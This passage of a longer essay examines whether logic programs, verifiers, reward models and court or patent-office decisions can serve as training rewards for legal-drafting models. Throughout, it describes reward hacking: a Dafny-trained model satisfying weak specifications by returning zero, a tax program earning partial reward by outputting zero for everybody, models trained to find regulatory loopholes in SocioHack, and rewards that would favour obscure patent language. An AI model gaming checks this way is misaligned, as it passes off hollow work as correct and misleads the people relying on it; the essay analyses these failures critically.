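A model judge's assessment of the £500 liability cap may change with the wording of the question, but a logic program always gives the same answer for the same facts. Using a logic program first requires *formalisation*, which means translating the legal text into a language in which a computer can check consequences.

### Rules and exceptions in code

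Statutes usually give a general rule and add the exceptions later, sometimes after many paragraphs. *Catala* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021) introduced a programming language that follows this order. The paper's main example is section 121 of the US tax code, on profit from selling a home. A seller who has owned and lived in the home for two of the last five years can exclude up to $250,000 of profit from taxable income. A later paragraph raises the limit to $500,000 for married couples who file jointly and meet further conditions.

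Catala represents a rule of this kind as

⟨e₁, …, eₙ | j : c⟩,

where c is the general result, j is the condition for it, and each e is an exception. The program then works as follows:

- If exactly one exception applies, it gives the result.
- If two or more exceptions apply, the program reports a conflict.
- If no exception applies and j is true, the result is c.
- If no exception applies and j is false, the program reports that the rule gives no result.

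The exception applies to a qualifying couple, so a $400,000 profit is tax-free. If the programmer forgets to mark the $500,000 limit as an exception, two limits apply at once and the program stops with a conflict. A conflict can also expose a real contradiction in the statute.

Once the rules are in code, a developer can check them automatically in two ways. A type check confirms that each operation suits the kind of data it works on. It would reject a program that compares a sum of money with a number of days, but accept one that uses $25,000 where it should use $250,000. The second check uses a solver, which searches for values that make a set of logical statements true. To test a property, such as "nobody owes a negative amount of tax", the developer has the solver search for a case that violates it. If no such case exists, the property holds for every input.

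*A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, gives the example of a park's price list. Low-season entry costs $37.50, and seniors get 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee and 10% tax. That comes to $35.75, so a senior with $35.40 apparently can't get in. But the park also sells credit for 60 cents per dollar, and using it limits the discount to 25%. The solver found that a senior who buys $15 of credit for $9 pays $35.34 in total. Two Claude models from 2025 had accepted the wrong answer.

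### A deadline, and a duty to act "promptly"

Deadlines suit this method well. Suppose a buyer in Germany has one month to pay from the arrival of a letter, which comes on Friday 29 January 2027. The German Civil Code gives the last day in four steps:

1. The day of the event does not count, so the month begins on Saturday 30 January.
2. The month ends on the day with the same number as the day of the event, which would be 29 February.
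3. There is no 29 February in 2027, so the month ends on Sunday 28 February.
4. A deadline that falls on a weekend or public holiday moves to the next working day, Monday 1 March.

A program can do this without error if it has the right rules, the date of arrival and the local holiday calendar, but it cannot settle a dispute about when the letter arrived.

Suppose the contract requires the buyer to report defects "promptly". A week might be fine for a spare machine in storage but far too slow for a delivery of fish. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart illustrated this problem with a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it may or may not cover a toy car or a tank on a war memorial. *Open texture* is the room for judgment that general legal words leave in unsettled cases. A formalisation can include a variable for whether the notice was prompt and derive what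 follows from it, but somebody has to decide whether that variable is true or false.

The parties may have chosen "promptly" over "within three working days" because they will trade many kinds of goods and want the period to vary. A reward that favoured terms a program can verify would push a model towards fixed periods, even for clients who are better off without them.

### A checker that supplies the reward

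In *Closing the Loop*, Armin Heydari and Torben Leowald propose training a model with rewards from such a checker. The model would translate legal text into an extended version of Catala rather than draft documents. Each translation would earn one of three rewards.

| Result of the check | Reward |
|---|---|
| The program passes the type check and its tests | Full |
| The program passes the type check but fails its tests | Partial |
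| The program fails the type check | None |

The tests would come from legal commentaries and worked examples, and GRPO would adjust the model.

Heydari and Leowald separate settled rules, such as deadlines and tax calculations, from open-textured questions. For a settled rule, the checker would certify that the result follows from the formalised rules, but for an open-textured question it would check only the structure of the argument. One of their open-textured examples is whether an activity affects trade between American states enough for Congress to regulate it. The language model would have to mark each of five factors as supporting, opposing or neutral, and give reasons. The checker would confirm that all five factors are there, but the model could still mark every one wrongly.

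Even the logical structure involves legal choices. In their version, if the activity is not economic, the law fails regardless of the other factors. The US Supreme Court was more cautious in *United States v. Morrison* (2000), saying it did not need to adopt a categorical rule against adding up the effects of non-economic activity.

Heydari and Leowald expect open texture to shrink as courts decide more cases. If a court has held that a moped is a vehicle because it is motorised and dangerously fast, whether a similar scooter is a vehicle is no longer an open question. Precedent often works this way, but one of their footnotes contains a counterexample. A federal appeals court held that precedent had settled that a dredge was not a "vessel", and the Supreme Court reversed the decision in 2005. A checker built on the earlier precedent would have rewarded the wrong answer.

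They say they have not benchmarked the proposal, so it is a theoretical argument. Their boldest claim is that the reward is "non-gameable in the relevant sense", because a sound checker rewards only what it can certify.

### Whether a model could game the checker

The checker certifies that a result follows from the program, but not that the program states the law correctly. The *specification gap* is the difference between what the law or the parties mean and what the formalisation expresses. Heydari and Leowald accept that this gap exists, but it weakens their claim more than they acknowledge. Similar training has been very successful in mathematics, but there the model usually receives a theorem to prove and cannot change it. In their proposal, the model writes the rules that the checker reasons from.

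The paper's summary of German law shows how a wrong rule could go unnoticed. Under it, the period ends on the day corresponding to "the day preceding the trigger". This is correct if the trigger is the first day that counts, but it puts the deadline a day early if the trigger is the event itself.

| Event | Correct deadline | Deadline under the wrong reading |
|---|---|---|
| Friday 29 January 2027 | Monday 1 March | Monday 1 March |
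| Wednesday 10 February 2027 | Wednesday 10 March | Tuesday 9 March |

Both programs would pass a test based on the January letter, because the short month and the weekend hide the error. Heydari and Leowald also want the solver to prove that the deadline never falls before the trigger and that the weekend rule never moves it earlier. The wrong program satisfies both properties too, but it would classify a payment made on 10 March as late when it was on time.

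A model could also exploit weak tests. Heydari and Leowald suggest, as an illustration, a finer reward that gives 10% for the type check, 20% for checks such as whether every input produces a result, and 20% for properties proved by the solver. A tax program that returns zero for everybody would pass the type check, give a result for every input and never produce a negative tax. It could earn half of the reward without getting any worked examples right. The worked examples account for another 40%, and the program would fail good ones. The reward is therefore about as hard to game as its tests, which people have to write.

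As one safeguard, software can generate thousands of inputs to test every exception, though someone still has to know the right answers. As another, the training plan includes translating each program back into ordinary language and comparing it with the source. A language model would presumably do this, and a model in training can learn to exploit a model that judges its work.

Lawyers can also check the code by reading it alongside the statute. Merigoux and colleagues tried this with 18 law students, using code with a planted error that reversed a "less than or equal to" sign. After a short explanation and 15 minutes of questions, seven students said they could certify that the code matched the law, but five of them had missed the error. Merigoux and colleagues found the result encouraging, since the students were French, had never programmed, and were reading American tax law. Specialists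 would probably do better, but five out of seven is a high error rate.

### A checker as the reward in software

The training in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) closely resembles the proposed training, but uses software instead of law. Tan trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to write programs that meet given specifications in Dafny, a language whose verifier can prove that a program meets its specification for every input. A program received a reward of 1 if the verifier accepted it, 0.1 if it only compiled, and 0 otherwise. *Closing the Loop* uses nearly the same tiers. Programs that altered the specification or switched off the verifier also received 0.

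The average reward on 265 tasks held back from training rose from 0.022 to 0.581, but Tan read some of the programs and found shortcuts. The specification for one task, about packing cowbells, required only a result of zero or more, so the model returned zero. Another specification included a function that calculated the answer, and the model called it. The verifier correctly accepted both programs because they met their specifications. Tan inspected only five tasks at each checkpoint, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from such shortcuts.

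Tan next used a language model to filter a larger collection of 2,334 tasks, removing those with unfaithful, revealing or trivial specifications, which left 1,149. Training on these was much harder. The reward on held-out tasks rose from 0.003 to 0.247, then fell to 0.097 by the end. In a further version, the model saw the verifier's error messages and had up to four attempts, and the share of verified programs rose from 9.7% to 31.1%.

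The last result is decent evidence that a model can learn something useful from a formal checker when the specifications are good. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with law. *NeuroNL2LTL* (Quansah and Bonnah, 2026) is closer to the legal task because it used a verifier's results as a reward for translating ordinary language into a logic of events over time, but it dealt with engineering specifications.

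### Valid code and correct code

Reports of accurate legal translation often measure something weaker than legal correctness. Four possible programs for the German deadline show the difference.

| Program | Valid syntax? | Passes the type check? | States the right rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has an unclosed bracket | No | No | No |
| Adds one month to a sum of money | Yes | No | No |
| Counts from the day before the event | Yes | Yes | No |
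| Counts from the day of the event | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Heydari and Leowald cite a figure of 88.8% as evidence that models can translate statutes into Catala. *Translating Tax Law to Code with LLMs* (Lorenzo, Pietromatera and Holzenberger, 2025) reports this figure for GPT-4.1, which was given provisions of French tax and benefits law with 16 examples of Catala code. It is the share of 89 test outputs with valid syntax, a lower standard than passing a type check. Without examples, the share was 2.2%.

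Lorenzo and colleagues also compared the outputs with code written by human experts. On a measure of structural difference, where 0% means identical, GPT-4.1 scored 43.2%. This overstates the errors somewhat, because code can be written differently and mean the same thing. In one sample, a model they had trained wrote "up to 30 April" where the expert had "before 1 May". Other differences were errors. One output omitted an exception that the French text introduced with "except in the case of", and another invented an end date. Some dates in the experts' code were not in the provision, so no translator could have found them there. Lorenzo and colleagues did not run the programs on test cases, and they do not claim that the code is usable without editing.

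Results are much better where trusted answers exist. Han, Takashima and Wei (2026), in *Law And Order*, translated US tax forms and their instructions into programs. The most advanced language model reached 66% accuracy by itself. Their system checked each cell of a form against tax returns prepared with human-written software, repaired the errors, and then got every cell right on 51 other returns. A tax form already breaks the law into small calculations with known answers, and most contracts have nothing comparable.

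*Closing the Loop* also cites the 99% "soundness" reported by Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025), who described an Amazon service that checks chatbot answers against a company's written policies. An and colleagues give the details in a later version of the paper. They define soundness as the share of all decisions that are not wrongful approvals, so a program that approved nothing would score 100%. The service made 1,689 decisions and approved 179 answers, 10 of them wrongly. Its soundness was therefore 99.4%, but it approved only 14.9% of the answers it should have approved.

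This caution makes sense for the service, because a doubtful answer can go to a person. The service's approval would be less suitable as a training reward. Most correct texts would earn nothing, and the share of approvals that were wrong, 5.6%, could grow once training favoured whatever the service approved.

The service reaches its high soundness by translating each answer three times and approving it only if the translations agree. Other researchers use agreement in similar ways. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) reports that repeated translation exposed hidden ambiguities in requirements for medical devices. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett translate a provision into logic, back into English and into logic again, and then compare the two logical versions. They tested the method on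 two Texas codes.

Agreement between models is some evidence that a translation is faithful, though models that share a misreading will also agree. The formulas themselves have to be compared, because *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) shows that a solver can give the same verdict when "greater than" in a formula is reversed to "less than".

### Testing a contract on fixed facts

Scenario testing applies these tools to a contract. The tester chooses a set of facts, uses the formalised contract to derive who owes what, and compares the result with what the parties want. A lawyer who asks "what happens if the goods arrive late and damaged?" does the same thing informally.

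*Towards Robust Legal Reasoning* (Kant, Nabi and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on a simplified hospital insurance policy. The policy excludes injuries from listed activities such as skydiving, and it also excludes anyone aged 80 or over. Some of DeepSeek-R1's translations of the policy into logic joined the exclusions with "and", so the insurer could refuse a claim only if both applied. Four made-up claims show the effect.

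| Person in hospital | Intended result | Exclusions joined by "or" | Exclusions joined by "and" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 45, fell at home | Insurer pays | Pays | Pays |
| Aged 45, hurt skydiving | Insurer does not pay | Does not pay | Pays |
| Aged 82, fell at home | Insurer does not pay | Does not pay | Pays |
| Aged 82, hurt skydiving | Insurer does not pay | Does not pay | Does not pay |

A reward for matching the intended results would give the "and" version half marks, whereas a count of drafting markers would give both versions nearly the same score. But if the tester wrote only the first and last scenarios, both versions would get full marks for matching the intended results.

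Kant and colleagues used nine insurance claims, including one from a police officer bitten by his son while off duty. They first asked seven models whether the policy covered each claim. Then they had the models translate the policy and the claims into Prolog, a logic programming language. Finally, they gave some models an expert's list of the facts every claim would contain. The table shows the average accuracy for three of the models.

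| Model | Direct answer | Unaided translation | Translation with the list of facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78% | 60% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 81% | 63% | 73% |
| OpenAI o1 (a preview version in the first two tests) | 88% | 89% | 100% |

Six of the seven models did worse with their own translations than with direct answers. The list of facts made the biggest difference, and an expert had decided which parts of the context it should cover. On two longer sections of a real student health plan, o1 reached 95% and 87% with expert guidance, while the other models scored between 37% and 72%. All these models are from 2024 or early 2025, and newer ones would very likely make fewer mistakes. With only nine claims, even a score of 100% leaves many situations untested.

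Some scenarios show that the parties have not decided what they want. An and colleagues examined an airline's refund policy under which passengers "may be entitled" to a refund if departure is at least five hours late. It was unclear whether this included passengers who waited and took the flight. A solver can show that both readings are possible, but the airline has to choose one.

The translation of the same policy also contained a contradiction. One rule refused refunds to anyone who missed a flight that operated, and another promised refunds to anyone denied boarding. The policy allowed exceptions in a different section, but the translation had not connected them. After people spent several hours correcting the translation, wrongful approvals fell from two to none in 62 tests, and the share of correct answers the service approved rose from 25% to 45.5%. About a third of the tests were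 new to the people making the corrections.

A developer could turn scenario tests into a reward for drafting. Lawyers would write the scenarios and the results the client wants, the model would draft the contract, and a separate program would translate the draft into logic and run the scenarios. No published study appears to have trained a drafting model this way, though Kant and colleagues suggest using feedback from a logic interpreter to train models to translate. The developer would have to hide some scenarios from the model, or it could write a clause for each one and cover nothing else.

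The translation into logic would also have to include relevant law from outside the contract. Testing the two ownership clauses that tied on a word count against a scenario in which the engineer invents a valve at Birch would show which one protects Acme, but only if the program includes the American rule on "hereby assigns". A program that contained only the boiler company's terms would wrongly apply the £500 cap to the homeowner.

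### Rules with an unwritten purpose

Even a thorough set of scenarios covers only the cases its writers thought of, and people who want to avoid a rule look for the cases those writers missed. *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (2025) describes earlier research in which virtual agents explored everything that a formal model of the law allowed. That approach requires translating the law into code, which takes a lot of work.

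Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, avoided translating legal text into logic by using a language model to simulate the consequences. Their test, SocioHack, contains 72 simulated rule systems. For 32 of these, they took real rules with known loopholes, such as the US rule on pre-arranged share sales by company insiders, and removed the amendments that had closed the loopholes. They then trained the model Qwen3-30B-A3B to write plans that would score well under the remaining rules. They did not prompt it to find loopholes.

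A second language model predicted what each plan would achieve. A plan that broke a written rule scored zero. A compliant plan scored between 0.5 and 1.5, depending on its rank among the other plans, plus another 0.5 if it beat the best score so far. Whenever a plan exploited a loophole, Liu and colleagues added a rule to close it, so the model writing the plans had to find another.

| Method | Share of the historical loopholes found | Share of strategies that matched a known loophole |
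|---|---|---|
| Sampling many plans without training | 53.75% | 84.34% |
| Reinforcement learning | 61.25% | 90.85% |

Training helped, but the untrained model had already found most of these loopholes. They are real loopholes described in news reports and policy documents, so the model may have memorized some of them. Liu and colleagues also used 40 invented rule systems, where memorization would help less, and training again produced the largest share of strategies that matched no loophole on their lists. The results depend on the simulator, although human reviewers accepted 89.8% of a sample of its interpretations of the plans.

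These rules have the same weakness as a formal checker used as a reward. They set out measurable conditions but leave part of their purpose unwritten, so training rewards a model for finding ways to meet the conditions without serving the purpose. A drafter could have a second model look for ways to obey a draft contract while defeating the client's purpose, then add each one to the scenarios. The list would probably never be complete, because in SocioHack each new rule redirected the search towards subtler loopholes.

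## Courts, patent offices and regulators as the source of the reward

Word counts, rubrics and logic programs are all substitutes for the decision of a court, a patent office or a regulator, so official decisions seem like the true score. They are difficult to train on because they arrive slowly, few documents receive one, and officials often disagree.

### Too slow for the training loop

A patent application takes two to four years to resolve (Crouch, 2026, *The Real-Time View*). Courts take longer and decide far fewer cases. The Federal Circuit decided 288 patent cases in 2024, and the median appeal took 19.5 months (Bagatell, 2025, *Fed. Circ. Patent Decisions In 2024*). The wait has since grown to more than 20 months, according to the law firm Sterne Kessler (2026), on top of the time in the trial court or the patent office. At 288 cases a year, the court would need about 53 years to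 supply the 15,232 scores that Sahoo and Shenk used in a four-hour run.

Filing thousands of experimental claims would also cost a lot in fees and waste examiners' time. The practical alternative is to train a reward model on past decisions and use it to score new texts almost instantly.

### A reward model trained on granted patents

The last of Lee's InstructPatentGPT experiments, after the ones that rewarded length and limiting terms, rewarded claims that resembled those of granted patents. Lee trained DistilBERT, a small language model with 66 million parameters, to tell the first claims of granted patents (scored 1) from those of published applications (scored 0), which Lee calls "pre-grant". Each of the eight fields had its own reward model. On claims held back from training, the models were right 70.3% to 76.8% of the time, whereas always answering "granted" would have been right 51%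 to 53%.

Lee then used PPO to train a claim-writing model against each reward model for 10,000 steps, which took about five days per field on one graphics processor. To test the models, Lee gave them the first 30 tokens of 1,000 claims in each field and had the reward model classify their output.

| Field | Accuracy of the reward model | Predicted grants before PPO | Predicted grants after PPO |
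|---|---|---|---|
| Language processing | 76.4% | 51.8% | 83.5% |
| Speech | 72.7% | 51.4% | 77.7% |
| Machine learning | 71.8% | 55.1% | 70.8% |
| Evolutionary computation | 70.3% | 47.1% | 57.2% |

The same reward model produced both the training score and the test result, so the increase shows that the training worked, but not that the claims improved. Lee warns against treating these predictions as the outcome of a real examination, let alone of litigation.

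The samples support this. One prompt began a claim to a car navigation system that generates text messages. The reward model gave the untrained version 0.26 and the trained version 0.88, and Lee also preferred the trained one. But the trained version never mentions text messages after the opening words. For a claim on recognising gestures, Lee preferred the untrained version. The trained one ends with a clause about "falsely producing sway of characters in speech".

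### What the reward model may have learned

Lee found the pre-grant claims through a table that links published applications to the patents they became. Most therefore seem to be earlier versions of claims that were later granted, and probably not claims that an examiner had finally refused. If so, the reward model learned to distinguish claims before examination from claims after it.

Length is an obvious clue to whether a claim has been granted, since claims usually grow during examination. In language processing, granted claims averaged 1,438 characters and pre-grant claims 828. But the trained models' claims grew only slightly, and their use of limiting terms hardly changed. The models may have picked up other traces of examination, such as the kind of detail applicants add when they reply to an examiner. Lee did not compare the reward model with a rule that uses only length, which would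 have shown how much the model had learned beyond length.

The reward model also receives only the claim, so it would give a claim to the silicone-sealed valve the same score whether or not an old catalogue showed one.

Lee would have preferred to use examiners' actual rejections, but those in a USPTO dataset covering 4.4 million letters from examiners to applicants lack the claim text needed for training. Lee suggests that future reward models for novelty and obviousness should also read the relevant passages of earlier documents. Those passages would add the missing context, but the labels would still come from examiners.

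### How far examiners differ

The USPTO sends each application to a unit that specialises in its technology, and the unit assigns it to an examiner at random. Schuster (2023), in *The Patent Examiner Sweepstakes*, used this random assignment to study what difference the examiner makes. Examiners who rarely reject claims as known or obvious tended to issue broader and more valuable patents. The study also found some evidence that examiners' decisions on novelty become more alike with experience, while their decisions on obviousness become less alike.

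Lemley and Sampat (2012) found that experienced examiners also grant more applications. Borella (2024), who studied examiners with unusually low allowance rates, writes that patent practitioners generally accept that the examiner can matter as much as the application. IPWatchdog (2018) plotted grant rates by examiner and showed that even groups of examiners who handle similar technology can have quite different rates.

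The office's standards also change over time. Crouch tracked the share of resolved applications that became patents in *The 20-Year Allowance Rate Arc* (2026).

| Date of filing | Share that became patents |
|---|---|
| 2001 | 71% |
| May 2006 | 59% |
| 2010 | 67% |
| 2015 | 74% |
| Early 2020 | 82% |

Applicants also abandon applications for business reasons, which may explain some of this swing. Policy is a clearer cause in *inter partes* review, in which a rival asks the USPTO to cancel a granted patent. The office agreed to hear about 65% of these challenges in October 2024 but only about 37% in February 2026, according to IPWatchdog's *USPTO Stats Show IPR Institution Rate Has Plummeted by 43%* (2026). The drop followed a new process for deciding which challenges to take, and it was too large for stronger patents to explain over only 16 months.

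### How far judges differ, and the limit this sets

American trial judges interpret disputed claim terms, and the Federal Circuit reviews their interpretations. Its reversal rate on this question peaked above 40%, according to *Informal Deference* (Anderson and Menell, 2013). The court restated its method of interpreting claims in 2005, and early studies suggested that little had changed. *Informal Deference* used a larger set of decisions, from 2000 to 2011, and found that reversals had become significantly less common. David Schwartz's *Practice Makes Perfect?* (2008) found no evidence that trial judges got better at interpreting claims as the Federal Circuit reviewed more of their rulings.

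Recent appeal statistics cover every issue in a case, so they do not show how often courts uphold a lower court's reading of a patent claim. A court can reverse because of the damages, or uphold a judgment despite a mistake about one term. Bagatell found that the Federal Circuit fully upheld 73% of the district court decisions it reviewed in 2024, compared with 57% in 2022. Sterne Kessler put the usual figure at about two-thirds.

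Disagreement between judges limits how accurate any verifier can be. Suppose that each of two equally qualified judges gives the majority view on a disputed term with probability p, independently of the other. They agree if both give that view or both depart from it, so their rate of agreement is

a = p² + (1 − p)²,

which gives

p = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2.

If two judges agree on 60% of these terms, a verifier that always gave the majority view would match a single judge on only about 72% of them, however good its legal reasoning. At 70% agreement, the limit is about 82%. The limit is somewhat lower if some terms are harder than others, and higher if the verifier knows which judge will decide.

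These figures are only illustrative. Appeal judges read the trial judge's reasons before they decide, so the two opinions are not independent. The limit also applies only to disputes worth appealing. Almost every judge would agree on what "comprising" means in an ordinary claim, so a verifier could be right about it nearly every time.

### Which documents get a decision

Most contracts never reach a court, and those that do don't represent the rest well. Suppose a buyer claims $1 million from a seller, and a trial would cost each of them $100,000. If both think the buyer has a 90% chance of winning, then after costs the buyer expects to gain $800,000 from a trial and the seller expects to lose $1 million, so both would do better with any settlement between those figures. A trial makes financial sense only if the buyer's estimate of the buyer's chance of winning is more than 20 percentage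 points above the seller's. Clear wording makes such a gap unlikely, so the disputes that reach judgment tend to involve unclear wording, unusual facts or an overconfident party.

A reward based on winning in court could be badly misleading because it ignores how often a clause leads to a judgment. Suppose 10,000 contracts have a clear delivery clause and 10,000 have a vague one. Ten disputes over the clear clause go to judgment, and the drafter's client wins five. Four hundred over the vague clause go to judgment, and the client wins 200. Both clauses have a 50% success rate, although the vague one led to 40 times as many judgments. Counting lawsuits would be more informative here, but would penalise clauses in large deals, where people have more reason to sue.

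Patent disputes have the same problem. Only 15% of the Patent Trial and Appeal Board's final decisions on *inter partes* challenges filed in fiscal year 2023 upheld every challenged claim, according to the *2024 PTAB Year in Review*. But challengers choose patents they expect to defeat, the patent office declines to review some challenges, and other cases settle. The USPTO's *Trial Stats February 2026* shows that settlements ended roughly 26% to 32% of proceedings each year from fiscal 2022 to 2025.

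*Low-Quality Patents in the Eye of the Beholder* (de Rassenfosse, Griffiths and Jaffe, 2021) tried to avoid this selection by comparing equivalent applications filed at several patent offices. Most of these applications would never lead to litigation. It concluded that patent quality was higher than previously thought, whereas estimates from litigation had suggested that the USPTO should have refused most of the patents it granted.

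Contracts have no second office to compare with, but a developer could ask people about agreements that never led to a dispute. In 2017 the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Lior Strahilevitz proposed that courts use surveys to learn how ordinary readers understand contract wording. A survey could work well for a consumer contract but would be less useful for a patent assignment, because few readers know that American courts treat "hereby assigns" and "agrees to assign" differently. A panel of lawyers would know, and the developer could give them a representative sample of contracts to read. This would remove the selection problem, but it would take lawyers' time and produce predictions of court decisions instead of actual ones.

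### A granted patent may be invalid

A patent has legal effect as soon as it is granted. American courts presume that it is valid, and a challenger needs clear and convincing evidence to prove otherwise. But courts can still disagree with the examiner. Knobbe Martens' *2025 Federal Circuit Year in Review* (2026) reports that in *Mondis v. LG* (2025), the Federal Circuit overturned an infringement verdict because the patent's original description did not support an amended claim that the examiner had allowed.

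The USPTO has also found mistakes in its own approvals. It reviewed allowed applications from large patent families for double patenting, an attempt to get a second patent on an obvious variation of one's own invention. When it found that the examiner had missed double patenting, about 60% of the applicants filed a "terminal disclaimer", giving up part of the patent's term or accepting similar limits, and about 30% of the cases led to an amendment, according to IPWatchdog's *USPTO Study into Applications with Large Patent Families Raises Questions* (2025).

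The patent office's standards sometimes diverge from those of the courts. John Squires became director of the USPTO in September 2025 and soon signalled a more generous approach to eligibility, which is whether something is the kind of invention a patent can cover. Borella and DeGroft (2026), who had long criticised the office's appeal board for almost always ruling against applicants on eligibility, saw "something resembling good news" in its decisions for the first time. But according to Bagatell's *Fed. Circ. Patent Decisions In 2025*, the Federal Circuit held claims eligible only once that year. A model trained on the office's recent approvals could therefore learn to write software claims that pass examination but fail in court.

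### An accepted filing may be misleading

Official responses to a company report are even less informative on their own. The US Securities and Exchange Commission receives reports electronically, and several things can happen afterwards.

| Response | What it is based on | What a developer can infer |
|---|---|---|
| The system accepts the report | Automatic checks of the file and its format | The submission was in the right form |
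| Staff review it and raise no questions | The report and other public information | They saw no problem worth pursuing |
| Staff send comments | The same information | Something needs explaining or changing, but may not be unlawful |
| The Commission brings a case | Often internal documents and testimony too | A defect is likely, though the company may contest it |

Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must review each listed company at least once every three years, which means they don't read many reports closely in the year they are filed. The SEC's filing system accepted Facebook's February 2017 report, which said that improper access to data "could" cause harm. In July 2019 the SEC accused Facebook of misleading investors by presenting such misuse as hypothetical. The company paid $100 million to settle without admitting or denying the charge. A reward based on acceptance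 would have scored that report as a success for more than two years.

Enforcement cases are better evidence, but there are few of them. The Commission also tends to find out about false statements when something goes wrong, such as a leak or a fall in the share price. If nothing goes wrong, the Commission may never investigate a company that makes the same false statement, and the statement would enter the training data as a good example.

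### When errors cancel out

A developer might accept all this and reply that a noisy score can still train a model if its errors are random. That is correct under certain conditions. Let r be 1 for a sound document and 0 for a defective one, and suppose officials reach the wrong result with probability e in either case. The average score is then

e + (1 − 2e)r.

If e is 0.2, sound documents receive an average reward of 0.8 and defective ones 0.2. The gap shrinks from 1 to 0.6, so training needs more examples. Training still favours sound documents for any e below 0.5.

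Random assignment helps, because a claim's wording does not determine whether it goes to a lenient examiner. Schuster treated the European Patent Office's decision on the same invention as correct and found that stricter American examiners were more likely to reach the same result. This suggests that American examiners' mistakes are more often wrongful grants than wrongful refusals. But if they wrongly granted every kind of defective claim equally often, sound claims would still score higher on average.

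The score becomes biased when the model can influence the chance of a mistake. Examiners have limited time and search for earlier inventions partly by their wording, so a claim that calls a spring a "resilient biasing element" may be harder to match with an old catalogue. Suppose a grant scores 1 and a refusal 0, and examiners wrongly refuse 20% of sound claims in plain language and wrongly grant 85% of defective claims in obscure language. The defective claims would average 0.85 and the sound ones 0.80, so training would favour obscure language.

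Changes in patent office policy can also lead a reward model to credit the wrong features. The phrase "deep neural network" was much more common in applications filed in 2020 than in 2006, and the patent office granted a far larger share of the later applications. A reward model trained on applications from both years might give credit for the phrase itself. The developer could reduce this error by comparing only claims from the same year and field.

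Errors also have to be independent to cancel out. If the office examined a claim many times, with a new examiner each time, the lenient and strict decisions would balance. In practice, the developer has only one outcome for most applications. A reward model that learns from an overly lenient or strict decision repeats that error whenever the drafting model writes something similar.

Even a reward that predicted every grant correctly would favour claims that are easy to get. The inventor of the silicone-sealed valve could claim a valve with a silicone seal, seven grooves on the stem and a blue body. An examiner would have less reason to refuse this claim than one to the silicone seal alone, but a competitor could avoid it by making the body a different colour.
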